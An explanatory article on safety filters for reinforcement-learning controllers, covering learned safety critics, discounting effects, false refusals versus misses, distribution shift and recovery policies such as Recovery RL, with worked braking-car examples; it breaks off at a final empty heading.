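# Predictive safety filters and learned catastrophe classifiers in reinforcement learning

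## What a safety filter does and what it must predict

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers, and checks every action the controller proposes. If the filter predicts that an action would lead to a serious failure, such as a collision, it substitutes another; otherwise it lets the action through unchanged. The controller may be a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a program that learned its behaviour from experience. The case for a filter is strongest for learned controllers, because engineers have trouble verifying them in advance and they make mistakes while still learning.

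Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce such a controller. A program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step, it observes the state of the environment (for a car, its position and speed), picks an action (brake, hold speed or accelerate) and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward expected over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions with results that are not yet known, which is called exploration. When a filter is present, the policy trained to earn reward is called the task policy, and its actions are only proposals.

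An agent learning by trial and error has no data about crashes until it crashes, and a penalty for crashing changes its policy only after a crash has happened. One crash is rarely enough, since the policy must also learn to avoid crashes at other speeds and in other places. Learning this way on a real road wrecks cars, whereas in a simulator it only uses computing time. A safety filter is meant to let the task policy explore without crashing, but a filter that has to learn has the same problem. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, points out that a risk estimate trained only on records of failure or no failure also learns only from failures, which makes it impractical to train on a robot that lacks a good simulator.

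### Predictor, threshold, fallback

A filter has three parts: a predictor that estimates what will follow from the proposed action, a threshold that turns that estimate into a decision to pass or block, and a fallback that supplies the action to take when the filter blocks. Hsu and colleagues call the predictor and threshold together a "monitor", and they distinguish two kinds. One kind evaluates a function of the state and action, which may be a risk estimate learned from past failures or a classifier trained on records of a human overseer blocking actions. The other simulates the future explicitly, usually by playing out a backup manoeuvre.

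Definitions of "safety filter" vary. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term only for devices that modify an action as little as possible, and calls those that reject or replace it "shields". Hsu and colleagues use "safety filter" for both, which is more convenient because both face the same prediction problem. An alarm alone does not qualify under either definition, because something must act on the warning and have a safe action to take.

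A filter that switches abruptly to the fallback leaves the task policy alone for as long as possible. However, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that it can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth between the two, when the task policy keeps steering towards the boundary. A filter can instead apply the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

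### Why immediate harm is the wrong thing to predict

The failure set is the set of states that the machine must never enter. For a car driving toward a wall, it contains every state in which the car has hit the wall. A filter that blocked only the actions leading directly into the failure set would be nearly useless.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and has no room to steer around the wall. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration: 400 / 16 = 25 m. At 24 m from the wall, the car is undamaged but can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it brakes fully, it hits the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s. A filter that checked ten times a second for a collision within the next tenth of a second would not intervene until the car was 2 m away, when full braking would reduce its speed only to about 19 m/s before impact.

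The filter must therefore predict the loss of recoverability. A state is recoverable if some available behaviour still avoids the failure set. A proposed action is a hazard if it enters the failure set or leads to a state that is no longer recoverable. An action that violates nothing now can make a later violation unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The paper applies this point to dialogue with an example in which a chatbot tells a child to heat food in a bowl. The advice leads to harm if the child later puts a metal bowl in the microwave, so the safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

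Suppose the car is 28 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed for the next tenth of a second. The predictor calculates that the car would then be 26 m from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s. Stopping from there takes 25 m, which leaves a margin of 1 m. This is above the threshold of zero, so the filter allows the action. A tenth of a second later, the task policy again proposes to hold speed. That would put the car 24 m from the wall with a margin of −1 m, so the filter blocks the action and the fallback applies full braking, which stops the car 1 m short of the wall.

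*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in general form. The filter simulates the proposed behaviour for one control interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. It accepts the proposal only if the whole simulated path avoids failure and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

In the example, the filter could rely on braking at 26 m because it had checked that option one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every step, since each accepted action preserves a way out. Hsu and colleagues prove the general result. If the machine starts in a state where the fallback passes the check, and the filter never allows an action that fails the check while the fallback passes it, then the machine stays out of the failure set under any task policy. The theorem assumes that a passed check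 implies the fallback can keep the machine safe afterwards. This assumption holds with exact physics and known brakes, but whether it holds with a learned predictor is an empirical question, and that uncertainty causes most of the difficulty in the field.

Recoverability depends on speed as well as distance. At 40 m/s the same car needs 100 m to stop. Wang and colleagues compute the recoverable states for a simulated vehicle on a race track and show that the faster it is moving, the farther it must be from the edges to be able to stay on the track.

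The choice of fallback also affects which actions a filter blocks. If there is an exit road just before the wall and the task policy would take it, a filter whose only fallback is straight-line braking will still block the approach. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of conservatism, the tendency to refuse safe actions. Many filters check whether a particular backup manoeuvre would work, even when continuing with the original plan would also be safe.

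### Misses and false refusals

A filter can let a hazard through (a miss, or false negative) or block a safe action (a false refusal, or false positive). Avoiding only one of these errors is trivial. For example, a filter that blocks every action has no misses. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot that never moves is safe from collisions in a static room, though some customers may not want it.

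Most learned predictors output an estimated risk between 0 and 1, and the threshold determines how the errors divide. Take an invented run of 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are hazards and 980 are safe:

| Block when estimated risk exceeds | Hazards blocked | Misses | Safe actions passed | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 8 | 970 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 3 | 920 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1 | 740 | 240 |

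Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 cuts the misses from 8 to 1 and raises the false refusals from 10 to 240. The last step, from the middle setting to 0.05, catches two more hazards but adds 180 false refusals. Because hazards are rare, most blocks are mistakes even at the middle setting (60 of 77). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better predictor.

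How many false alarms a filter should accept to avoid a miss depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) compares elevator doors with fighter aircraft. Doors that reopen for no reason are a small nuisance, but doors that close on a person are much worse, so designers accept many false alarms. In a fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can also lead pilots to switch the system off, after which it misses every real danger. During the development of the F-16's ground-collision system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do this. The designers therefore measured how late pilots themselves would start an aggressive recovery, and decided that an automatic manoeuvre counts as free of nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

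### Situations unlike the training data

The braking filter uses a deceleration of 8 m/s², which somebody measured or a model learned on dry roads. On a wet road the brakes might manage only 5 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 40 m. The filter still uses 25 m, which is correct for the roads in the data. It therefore doesn't brake until the car is 26 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at nearly 12 m/s.

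Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a predictor was trained on and those in which it is used. It especially threatens learned filters because their error rates come from data. Hsu and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for learned monitors assume that the training environments and the conditions of use come from the same distribution. Engineers of automated vehicles handle part of the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, but a person or another system must still detect when the car has left that domain.

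A related idea is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. For example, a few hundred test stops would settle how well this car brakes on wet asphalt. In contrast, past data can give little more than the probability that a gust of wind will come in the next second. A filter that could measure its own epistemic uncertainty could brake early on unfamiliar roads. But an ordinary neural network returns a number for every input, and its output may not indicate lower confidence when the input is unlike its training data.

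### How a filter differs from a penalty or a cost limit

Designers can also build safety into what the agent learns. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a failure occurs, so the agent weighs the risk of failure against the other rewards it could earn. If a shortcut past the wall earns 2 extra units of reward and carries a 1% chance of a crash, a penalty of 100 lowers the expected reward by only 1, and the best policy takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 would rule it out, but large penalties can also make standing still the best policy. Hobbs and colleagues object that penalty weights are hard to set and that no setting guarantees safety in operation.

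A second method trains the agent to maximise reward subject to a limit on expected failures, such as 0.01 crashes per episode. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a reward penalty for crashing. But the limit applies to an average, so a policy that crashes once every hundred episodes still satisfies it. Neither method checks an individual action before the agent takes it.

A safety filter can block unsafe actions from the start of training, when the task policy knows nothing. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, one that blocks only hazards and misses none, the task policy can pursue reward as if failure were impossible and still reach the best performance that any safe policy could achieve. They add that computing such a filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. Real filters also sometimes aim at a probability of safety below one, so some failures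 remain possible even if every assumption holds. Filters therefore differ from penalties and budgets partly in degree, but a filter also checks each action, and that check is only as good as the prediction it relies on.

### Where the idea comes from

The working examples come from aviation, where the approach is called run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on these jets since late 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually projects the path this recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when the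 path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance.

In the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs studied games of pursuit at the RAND Corporation and showed that the yes-or-no question of whether the pursuer catches the evader can be replaced by the graded question of how close the pursuer gets. Reachability analysis applies the same idea to safety. For each state, it computes the smallest distance to failure that the machine will reach if it acts as well as possible from then on. For the braking car, this value is 1 m at 26 m from the wall and −1 m at 24 m. States with a value of zero or more are recoverable, and the action that keeps the value highest is the fallback, so a single function supplies all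 three parts of a filter.

Computation limits the classical method, which stores the value on a grid over all states, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, too few for a walking robot, let alone a camera image. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues still recommended grids for small systems with known equations and learned approximations for large ones. *The Safety Filter* gives a single description of these lines of work. It states that neural-network risk estimates have proved useful in practice, but that filters relying on them alone come with no guarantees.

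## Safety critics: estimating the chance of future failure

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of future failure after a given action in a given state. In a filter, it serves as the predictor. It can learn from a log of the agent's states and actions with the failure states flagged, so nobody has to write down equations of motion or judge individual actions.

### The recursion

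Let c be 1 if the state s is a failed state and 0 otherwise, and let every episode end at the first failure. In a failed state, the chance of failure is 1. In any other state, it is the average chance of failure one step later, taken over the states s′ that might follow and the actions a′ that the policy might choose there. One equation covers both cases:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here E stands for the average, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − c) removes the future term after a failure, so each failure counts once and the score never exceeds 1. If γ is 1, the score is the probability that the agent eventually fails, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. For example, an action has a score of 0.05 if it has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a score of 0 and a 10% chance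 of leading to a state with a score of 0.5.

A γ below 1 gives the equation a single solution. For a car parked forever in a safe place, the undiscounted equation requires only that the score equal itself, so 0 and 0.7 both satisfy it. With γ = 0.9, the score must equal 0.9 times itself, and only 0 does. More generally, the recursion is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated passes converge on the single solution.

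In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on logged transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the next state and whether the agent had failed. For each transition, they compute the right-hand side of the equation as a target, using a delayed copy of the network for the next-step estimate so that the target doesn't shift at every update. They then adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its output, Q(s,a), and this target.

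Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. The state just before a crash gets a high score first, then the state before that, so information about the crash spreads backwards through the log. Eventually an action can get a high score even if no crash followed it in the log, because it leads to a state from which other episodes crashed.

The filter blocks any action whose score exceeds the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues draw several candidate actions from the task policy, discard the blocked ones and choose among the rest, favouring those the task policy prefers. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. The critic then determines the fallback as well as predicting failure, so a single error can make both wrong. Other designs, such as Recovery RL, hand control to a separate recovery policy. Designs also differ in which policy they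 assume will choose the next action, a′, in the recursion.

### What discounting does

Discounting makes a failure count for less the further away it is. A failure that is certain to happen n steps ahead scores γⁿ, so with γ = 0.9, one that is 20 steps ahead scores 0.12.

On a damp road, the braking car needs 30 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the critic's scores are based on the car holding its speed. With ten decisions a second, the car covers 2 m per step, so it must start braking at least 15 steps before the wall. At 40 m, the crash is 20 steps away and the score is 0.12. If the threshold is 0.3, the filter passes the action until the crash is 11 steps away, when the score reaches 0.31. The car is then 22 m from the wall and hits it at about 10 m/s, even under full braking. The car crashes although the critic has no errors, since every score satisfies the recursion.

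A discounted score depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would come. An action with a 13.5% chance of failure on the next step, and no danger afterwards, also scores 0.12. A threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the designer accepts a 30% chance of failure. *SEVI* (2026), a robot manipulation method, sets its thresholds from 50 successful and 50 failed trial runs. The thresholds are 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for transporting a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug.

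Discounting lowers the estimated probability, which makes danger look smaller if the critic predicts failure and makes safe plans look worse if it predicts success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares discounted estimates with the true probability of reaching a goal without failing, and reports that a correction factor makes the estimates much less conservative.

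One remedy is to lower the threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the physics is deterministic and every unrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps, a threshold of γ^H (0.12 for γ = 0.9 and H = 20) keeps the agent out of all unrecoverable states. The proof requires an exact critic that scores each action as if the agent then made the best possible recovery, so every recoverable state scores 0. With a learned critic, the gap between the scores of recoverable and unrecoverable states is so narrow that small errors lead to missed unsafe actions or rejected safe ones.

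If γ is raised to 0.99, a failure that is certain to occur in 20 steps scores 0.82. But the score for the car in the example would then cross the threshold of 0.3 at 119 steps, or 238 m, from the wall, and the filter would block most of a safe approach.

A critic can also predict failure within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. They trained the critics on flat ground, then tested them with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critics were harder to train and tended to be too cautious on the uneven ground, and the extra interventions could make the robot fail more often.

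### A safety margin in place of a probability

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, train a critic to estimate the value from reachability analysis, the worst margin along the best escape. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion in its plain form:

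V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The maximum selects the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin met along the way. Nothing is added up or averaged.

A probability critic estimates how likely failure is, while a margin critic estimates how close the system comes to failure. If one car always stops 10 m short of a wall and another always stops 10 cm short, both have a failure probability of 0, but their margins are 10 m and 0.1 m. If the first car's brakes fail once in a hundred approaches, the probability critic gives 0.01. A margin critic that allows for the worst disturbance gives a negative number, however rare brake failure is, while one that ignores brake failure still gives 10 m.

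Training a probability critic only requires a flag on each failed state, while training a margin critic requires a number for every state. That number is easy to define when it is the distance to a wall, but hard to define for a camera image of a robot holding a bag. However, the margin critic gets useful data from every near miss, even before anything has crashed.

The plain recursion has the same defect as the undiscounted probability. For a car parked 5 m from a wall, it requires only that V = min{5, V}, which is true of 5 but also of 3 or −2. Fisac and colleagues therefore discount it, in the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Without random disturbances, it reads:

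V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The discounted safety Bellman equation has a single solution, which ordinary reinforcement learning can approximate. Fisac and colleagues checked learned values against exact solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grid-based methods.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. If the episode may end before the crash, the present margin gets some of the weight, and a state where a crash is unavoidable can look safe. At 24 m from the wall on the dry road, the true value is −1 m. The discounted recursion gives about +12 m for γ = 0.9, +1 m for γ = 0.99 and −0.8 m for γ = 0.999. A filter that blocks negative values would miss this hazard at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

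Recent work criticises the method on these grounds. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount ad hoc and objects that a learned approximation is not guaranteed to converge to the exact solution. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter with this kind of critic, describes the result as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a new recursion that is still a contraction but keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in place, and its results in numerical tests closely match the classical solutions. The older form is still widely used, and Wang and colleagues judge it very effective for large systems with unknown equations.

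### From intrinsic fear to conservative critics

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early method related to the safety critic, though it did not block actions. The paper studied agents that kept repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. As an agent improves, catastrophes become a tiny share of its training data, the network forgets them, and the policy gradually returns to the behavior that causes them. In one toy game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. A standard deep Q-network, which learns the expected reward of each action, first learned to stay on the hill but later switched to always walking uphill.

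The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states into a "danger" store and the earlier ones into a "safe" store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so old catastrophes never drop out of its data. The program multiplies the predicted danger by a constant and subtracts the result from the agent's learning target, so the method is a penalty rather than a filter. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs.

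The results also showed that early warning matters. On a pole-balancing task, a fear model with a five-step horizon sometimes failed badly because it gave warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers settled on 20 steps for that task. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids the agent had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward, but in Seaquest it earned more reward with about as many deaths as before.

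Srinivasan and colleagues used the predicted chance of failure to block risky actions. Their agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, then learns a harder one while the critic screens its actions. In simulation, an agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot learning to run at 0.4 m/s after practising at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time with the critic and roughly three times as often without it. A robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the agent without the critic became better at the task, which suggests that the critic was also blocking useful actions.

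Their paper proves that the agent stays within the chosen level of risk if the critic is exact and the practice data covers everything the agent meets later. The researchers state that they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because a new task is meant to make the agent do new things.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with unfamiliar actions by deliberately overestimating their risk. They train the critic to minimise

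α · (average Q on logged actions − average Q on the task policy's actions) + ½ · (Q − target)²

The last part is the usual recursion error. The first part, weighted by α, raises the risk scores of actions that the task policy would choose now and lowers those of actions in the log. The two averages cancel if the task policy behaves as it did in the log. A new action's score is only raised, so it stays high until the log contains evidence about that action.

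In five simulated tasks, this method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Stricter limits on failure slowed learning. Even with the limit at zero, the agents failed quite a few times at the start, when the critic was almost untrained. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same idea to critics trained on fixed logs, pushing the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a set minimum.

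### Too few failures

When only the final state is flagged, a critic must learn which earlier states were dangerous, often from few examples. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) maps the scores of such a critic in a simulated highway task. The scores are high at the crash and near zero elsewhere, even in states already dangerously close to other vehicles. As in the discounting example, a filter using this critic would act too late because the scores stay low until the crash, but here the low scores come from the data.

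A low score can also mean that the critic has no data for that region. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges that a method trained on failure labels may have difficulty distinguishing a safe region from one that the log barely covers.

Safety critics seem to do better in states that the agent visits. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares a critic's predictions for a four-legged robot with what later happened, and finds a rank correlation of 0.773, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is good enough to choose which situations the robot should practise. A filter also needs scores of the right size, because it compares each one with a fixed threshold. If every score were half its proper size, the order would be unchanged, but the filter would miss many hazards.

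### Errors that feed on themselves

Bootstrapping passes errors in the critic's estimates back to earlier states, and choosing low-risk actions biases the estimates downwards. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's estimates are independent, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 0.15. If the target for the previous state is based on the action that looks safer, it uses this lower estimate. The same selection can add more bias at each earlier state, so the bias accumulates.

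Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Their critics use the same kind of recursion to estimate accumulated safety costs. For two standard training methods, they compared the estimates with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found consistent and significant underestimation in several environments.

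The task policy makes the problem worse because it searches for reward among the actions that pass. A dangerous shortcut that the critic scores too low goes through, earns reward and becomes more frequent. The critic's average error can therefore be much larger on the actions the policy proposes than on random actions. Resampling has a similar effect. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw up to 100 candidates and take the one with the lowest score. If all 100 are hazards and the critic misses each with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

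Gao and colleagues counter the bias by storing unsafe states and adding an extra cost, whose size depends on the measured error, to states that resemble them. This brought the bias close to zero and reduced violations. Adding the same cost to every state worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) instead trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement. This raises the estimated risk most where the critics have least data, but it leaves the task policy fewer actions to choose from.

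### Estimates that go stale

A critic's estimate of the chance of failure depends on what the agent will do next, which changes during training. Old estimates become too high if the task policy grows more careful and too low if it grows bolder. *EigenSafe* reports that a critic learning alongside its policy may overestimate safety until the policy settles.

How stale old data becomes depends on the critic's design. A logged transition records the physics of one step, which stays the same when the policy changes, so a critic that bootstraps can use it to recompute what would happen under the current policy. A label such as "failed within 25 steps" also reflects the old policy's later choices, so updating it requires running the episode again. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on fresh episodes for a related reason. Early in training, the policy behaves recklessly even after a cautious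 action, which makes the cautious action look dangerous.

Discarding old data brings back the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. Ten years later, Ju and colleagues use a remedy much like theirs. They store safe and unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each store. They also train several critics and give extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates. In their simulations, a robot with this filter stayed upright more often under random pushes and corrupted actions than a robot with no filter or one with an earlier kind of learned filter.

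Freezing the critic after pretraining keeps it from forgetting, but the agent may reach states that were rare in the critic's training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the training data comes from a cautious policy that may never grasp the bag it is supposed to move, so the critic has hardly any data on the grasping and dragging it must later evaluate. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the number of mistakes depended heavily on the pretrained safety policy. With one policy, the agent made no mistakes in three training runs, and with the worst one it made more than 25. In the pole-balancing task, every mistake came after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the failure.

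## Recovery policies and learning behind a filter

Blocking an action only helps if the replacement works. The filter must supply that replacement within the same control step, often when little room for error remains. It can use the nearest safe action, a fixed manoeuvre or a learned recovery policy, or it can respond by resetting the system to its starting position or handing control to a human operator.

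### What can replace a blocked action

A filter interferes least when it replaces a proposed action with the nearest safe one. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 83 people in a racing simulator. At each step, the filter made the smallest change to the driver's steering, throttle and braking that preserved a set fraction of the current safety margin, so corrections began early and grew gradually. A second filter used the same critic but took full control at the last moment. Drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter and found it more comfortable, with no loss of safety.

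The smallest change that makes an action safe can still be bad for the task. A filter may correct a robot heading straight for a pillar just enough to stop it, when a larger turn would have taken it around the pillar. Sometimes no safe action is left. *FAITH* covers this case with a network that keeps changes small but gives far more weight to any predicted harm above the limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the network picks roughly the least harmful one. When a strong push left a humanoid robot unable to both stay upright and keep clear of a person, the robot fell away from the person.

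Engineers can test a fixed manoeuvre such as braking in advance, but stopping is dangerous in some tasks. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Kim and colleagues simulate a robot in a corridor with a moving obstacle. The obstacle is as wide as the corridor and travels at 3 m/s, while the robot can reach only 1.5 m/s, so the robot can neither stand still safely nor outrun it. The backup manoeuvre is to drive into a side pocket. Two of the three filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached its goal. The third also evaluated plans that switched to the backup later, so the robot waited in the pocket once and then drove to the goal.

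A reset policy learns to return the agent to its starting position. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train one alongside the task policy, with a value function that estimates whether the reset would succeed. If the estimate drops too low, the reset policy takes over before the agent does something it cannot undo. This reduced how often a person had to reset the environment. But the method rules out any task with an irreversible step, such as cracking an egg, and a full reset wastes time when a small retreat would be enough.

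A human can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but needs time to notice the problem and take over. In the braking example, one second of delay uses up 20 m. Human takeover therefore suits slow tasks, or machines that can wait safely for help.

### Recovery RL

A learned recovery policy can suit tasks for which nobody knows a good manoeuvre in advance. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) learn both the predictor and the fallback, starting from recorded examples of violations. For navigation tasks, they collect these examples by placing the agent at random and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot must pull a block from a group without toppling any, the recorded data contain 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contain violations. The data don't need to show the task being done successfully.

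A safety critic and a recovery policy train on this log before the task policy takes its first action. The critic then scores each action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy acts instead whenever the score exceeds the threshold. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's score. All three keep learning as the agent gains experience.

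The researchers tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free policy is a network that directly outputs an action with a low risk score. The model-based policy uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk score. Both did well in navigation, but the model-based policy was much better at extracting blocks. The researchers suggest that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

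The discount factor and threshold can limit the filter to catching failures only a few steps ahead. On the physical robot, the discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold 0.05. A failure certain to happen five steps ahead scores 0.55⁵, just over 0.05, so it triggers the recovery policy, but one six steps ahead does not. Five steps of warning may be enough for a slow robot arm, but the braking car needs 13.

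The six simulated tasks were three navigation tasks in which the agent knows its position, a maze seen only through images, and block extraction with and without a moving arm in the way. The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods:

- a fixed reward penalty for each violation
- a reward penalty based on the critic's score
- a limit on predicted risk, enforced by a weight that adjusts during training
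- a similar method whose weight shrinks to zero over time
- the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, which adds screening by the critic to the adjustable weight

All except the fixed penalty used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mostly tests how best to use a critic.

The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. In the physical experiment, a surgical research robot had to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL did about three times better on this task, but the comparison included only one of the five earlier methods and only three runs per method.

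This measure doesn't show how often the agent fails. Nine successes with no violations and 99 successes with nine violations both score 10. In block extraction with the moving arm, Recovery RL also completed fewer tasks than the next best method.

The researchers then tested the system on block extraction with parts removed. It did much worse without pretraining. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance much less. The system still did well when the log was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, but not with smaller logs.

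They also recorded which policy was in control when violations happened. In block extraction without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in 95% of violations for the model-free version and 98% for the model-based one. With the moving arm, the figures were 55% and 27%. On the physical robot the figure was zero, so the critic missed every violation there. The critic may also have contributed to the violations in block extraction without the moving arm, because a violation that follows a late alarm is counted as a failure of the recovery policy.

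### Whose future should the critic predict?

A critic's score depends on which policy it expects to follow the proposed action. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the untrained task policy never brakes. If the critic scores actions under the task policy, holding speed gets a score of 1 without discounting, because a crash is certain. If it scores them under a recovery policy that brakes, holding speed gets 0, because the car needs only 25 m to stop. The first critic therefore blocks holding speed even though the recovery policy could easily stop the car afterward.

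Such refusals can persist because they keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the critic. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a learner who drives off narrow roads a few times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises there again. The learner could keep practising if an expert were ready to take over.

Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic for the task and recovery policies acting together. Zhang and colleagues instead describe it as a critic of the task policy, and argue that it starts out too pessimistic because the task policy is untrained during pretraining. Their own critic assumes that the recovery policy takes over right after the proposed action. They prove that, with exact critics and the same threshold, this assumption never shrinks the set of policies the agent may explore, because the best recovery policy is at least as safe as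 any task policy.

They tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. Their results for the three harder tasks were:

| Robot | Method | Return | Violation rate in tests | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | No filter | 12.6 | 75% | 12,375 |
| | Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| | Dead-end avoidance | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |
| Car | No filter | 16.7 | 73% | 14,850 |
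| | Recovery RL | 1.8 | 4.3% | 1,006 |
| | Dead-end avoidance | 15.4 | 9.1% | 786 |
| Four-legged | No filter | 17.0 | 91% | 31,450 |
| | Recovery RL | 7.0 | 22% | 546 |
| | Dead-end avoidance | 7.0 | 4.8% | 706 |

The new method earned far more reward than Recovery RL with the point and car robots, but its effect on safety was mixed. The car had more violations in tests, and the four-legged robot had more during training. The new method also trains its critic differently and freezes it before the task policy starts learning, so the comparison changes several things at once. Giving Recovery RL a similar training method made it much less conservative, though it still intervened often.

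A cleaner comparison is to put each pretrained filter in front of a task policy that was trained without one. With the point robot, the Recovery RL filter replaced 55% of actions and the return was 5.5, while the dead-end filter replaced 28% and the return was 10.6. Violations fell from 11.6% of test episodes to none in 500.

This gain comes with heavier reliance on the recovery policy. If the critic evaluates states under perfect braking, the filter lets the car approach to the last point from which braking works. If the recovery policy then brakes late or too gently, the car crashes. Evaluating states under the worse task policy would have stopped the approach earlier, leaving some room for error in the recovery policy.

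### What the task policy learns from a blocked action

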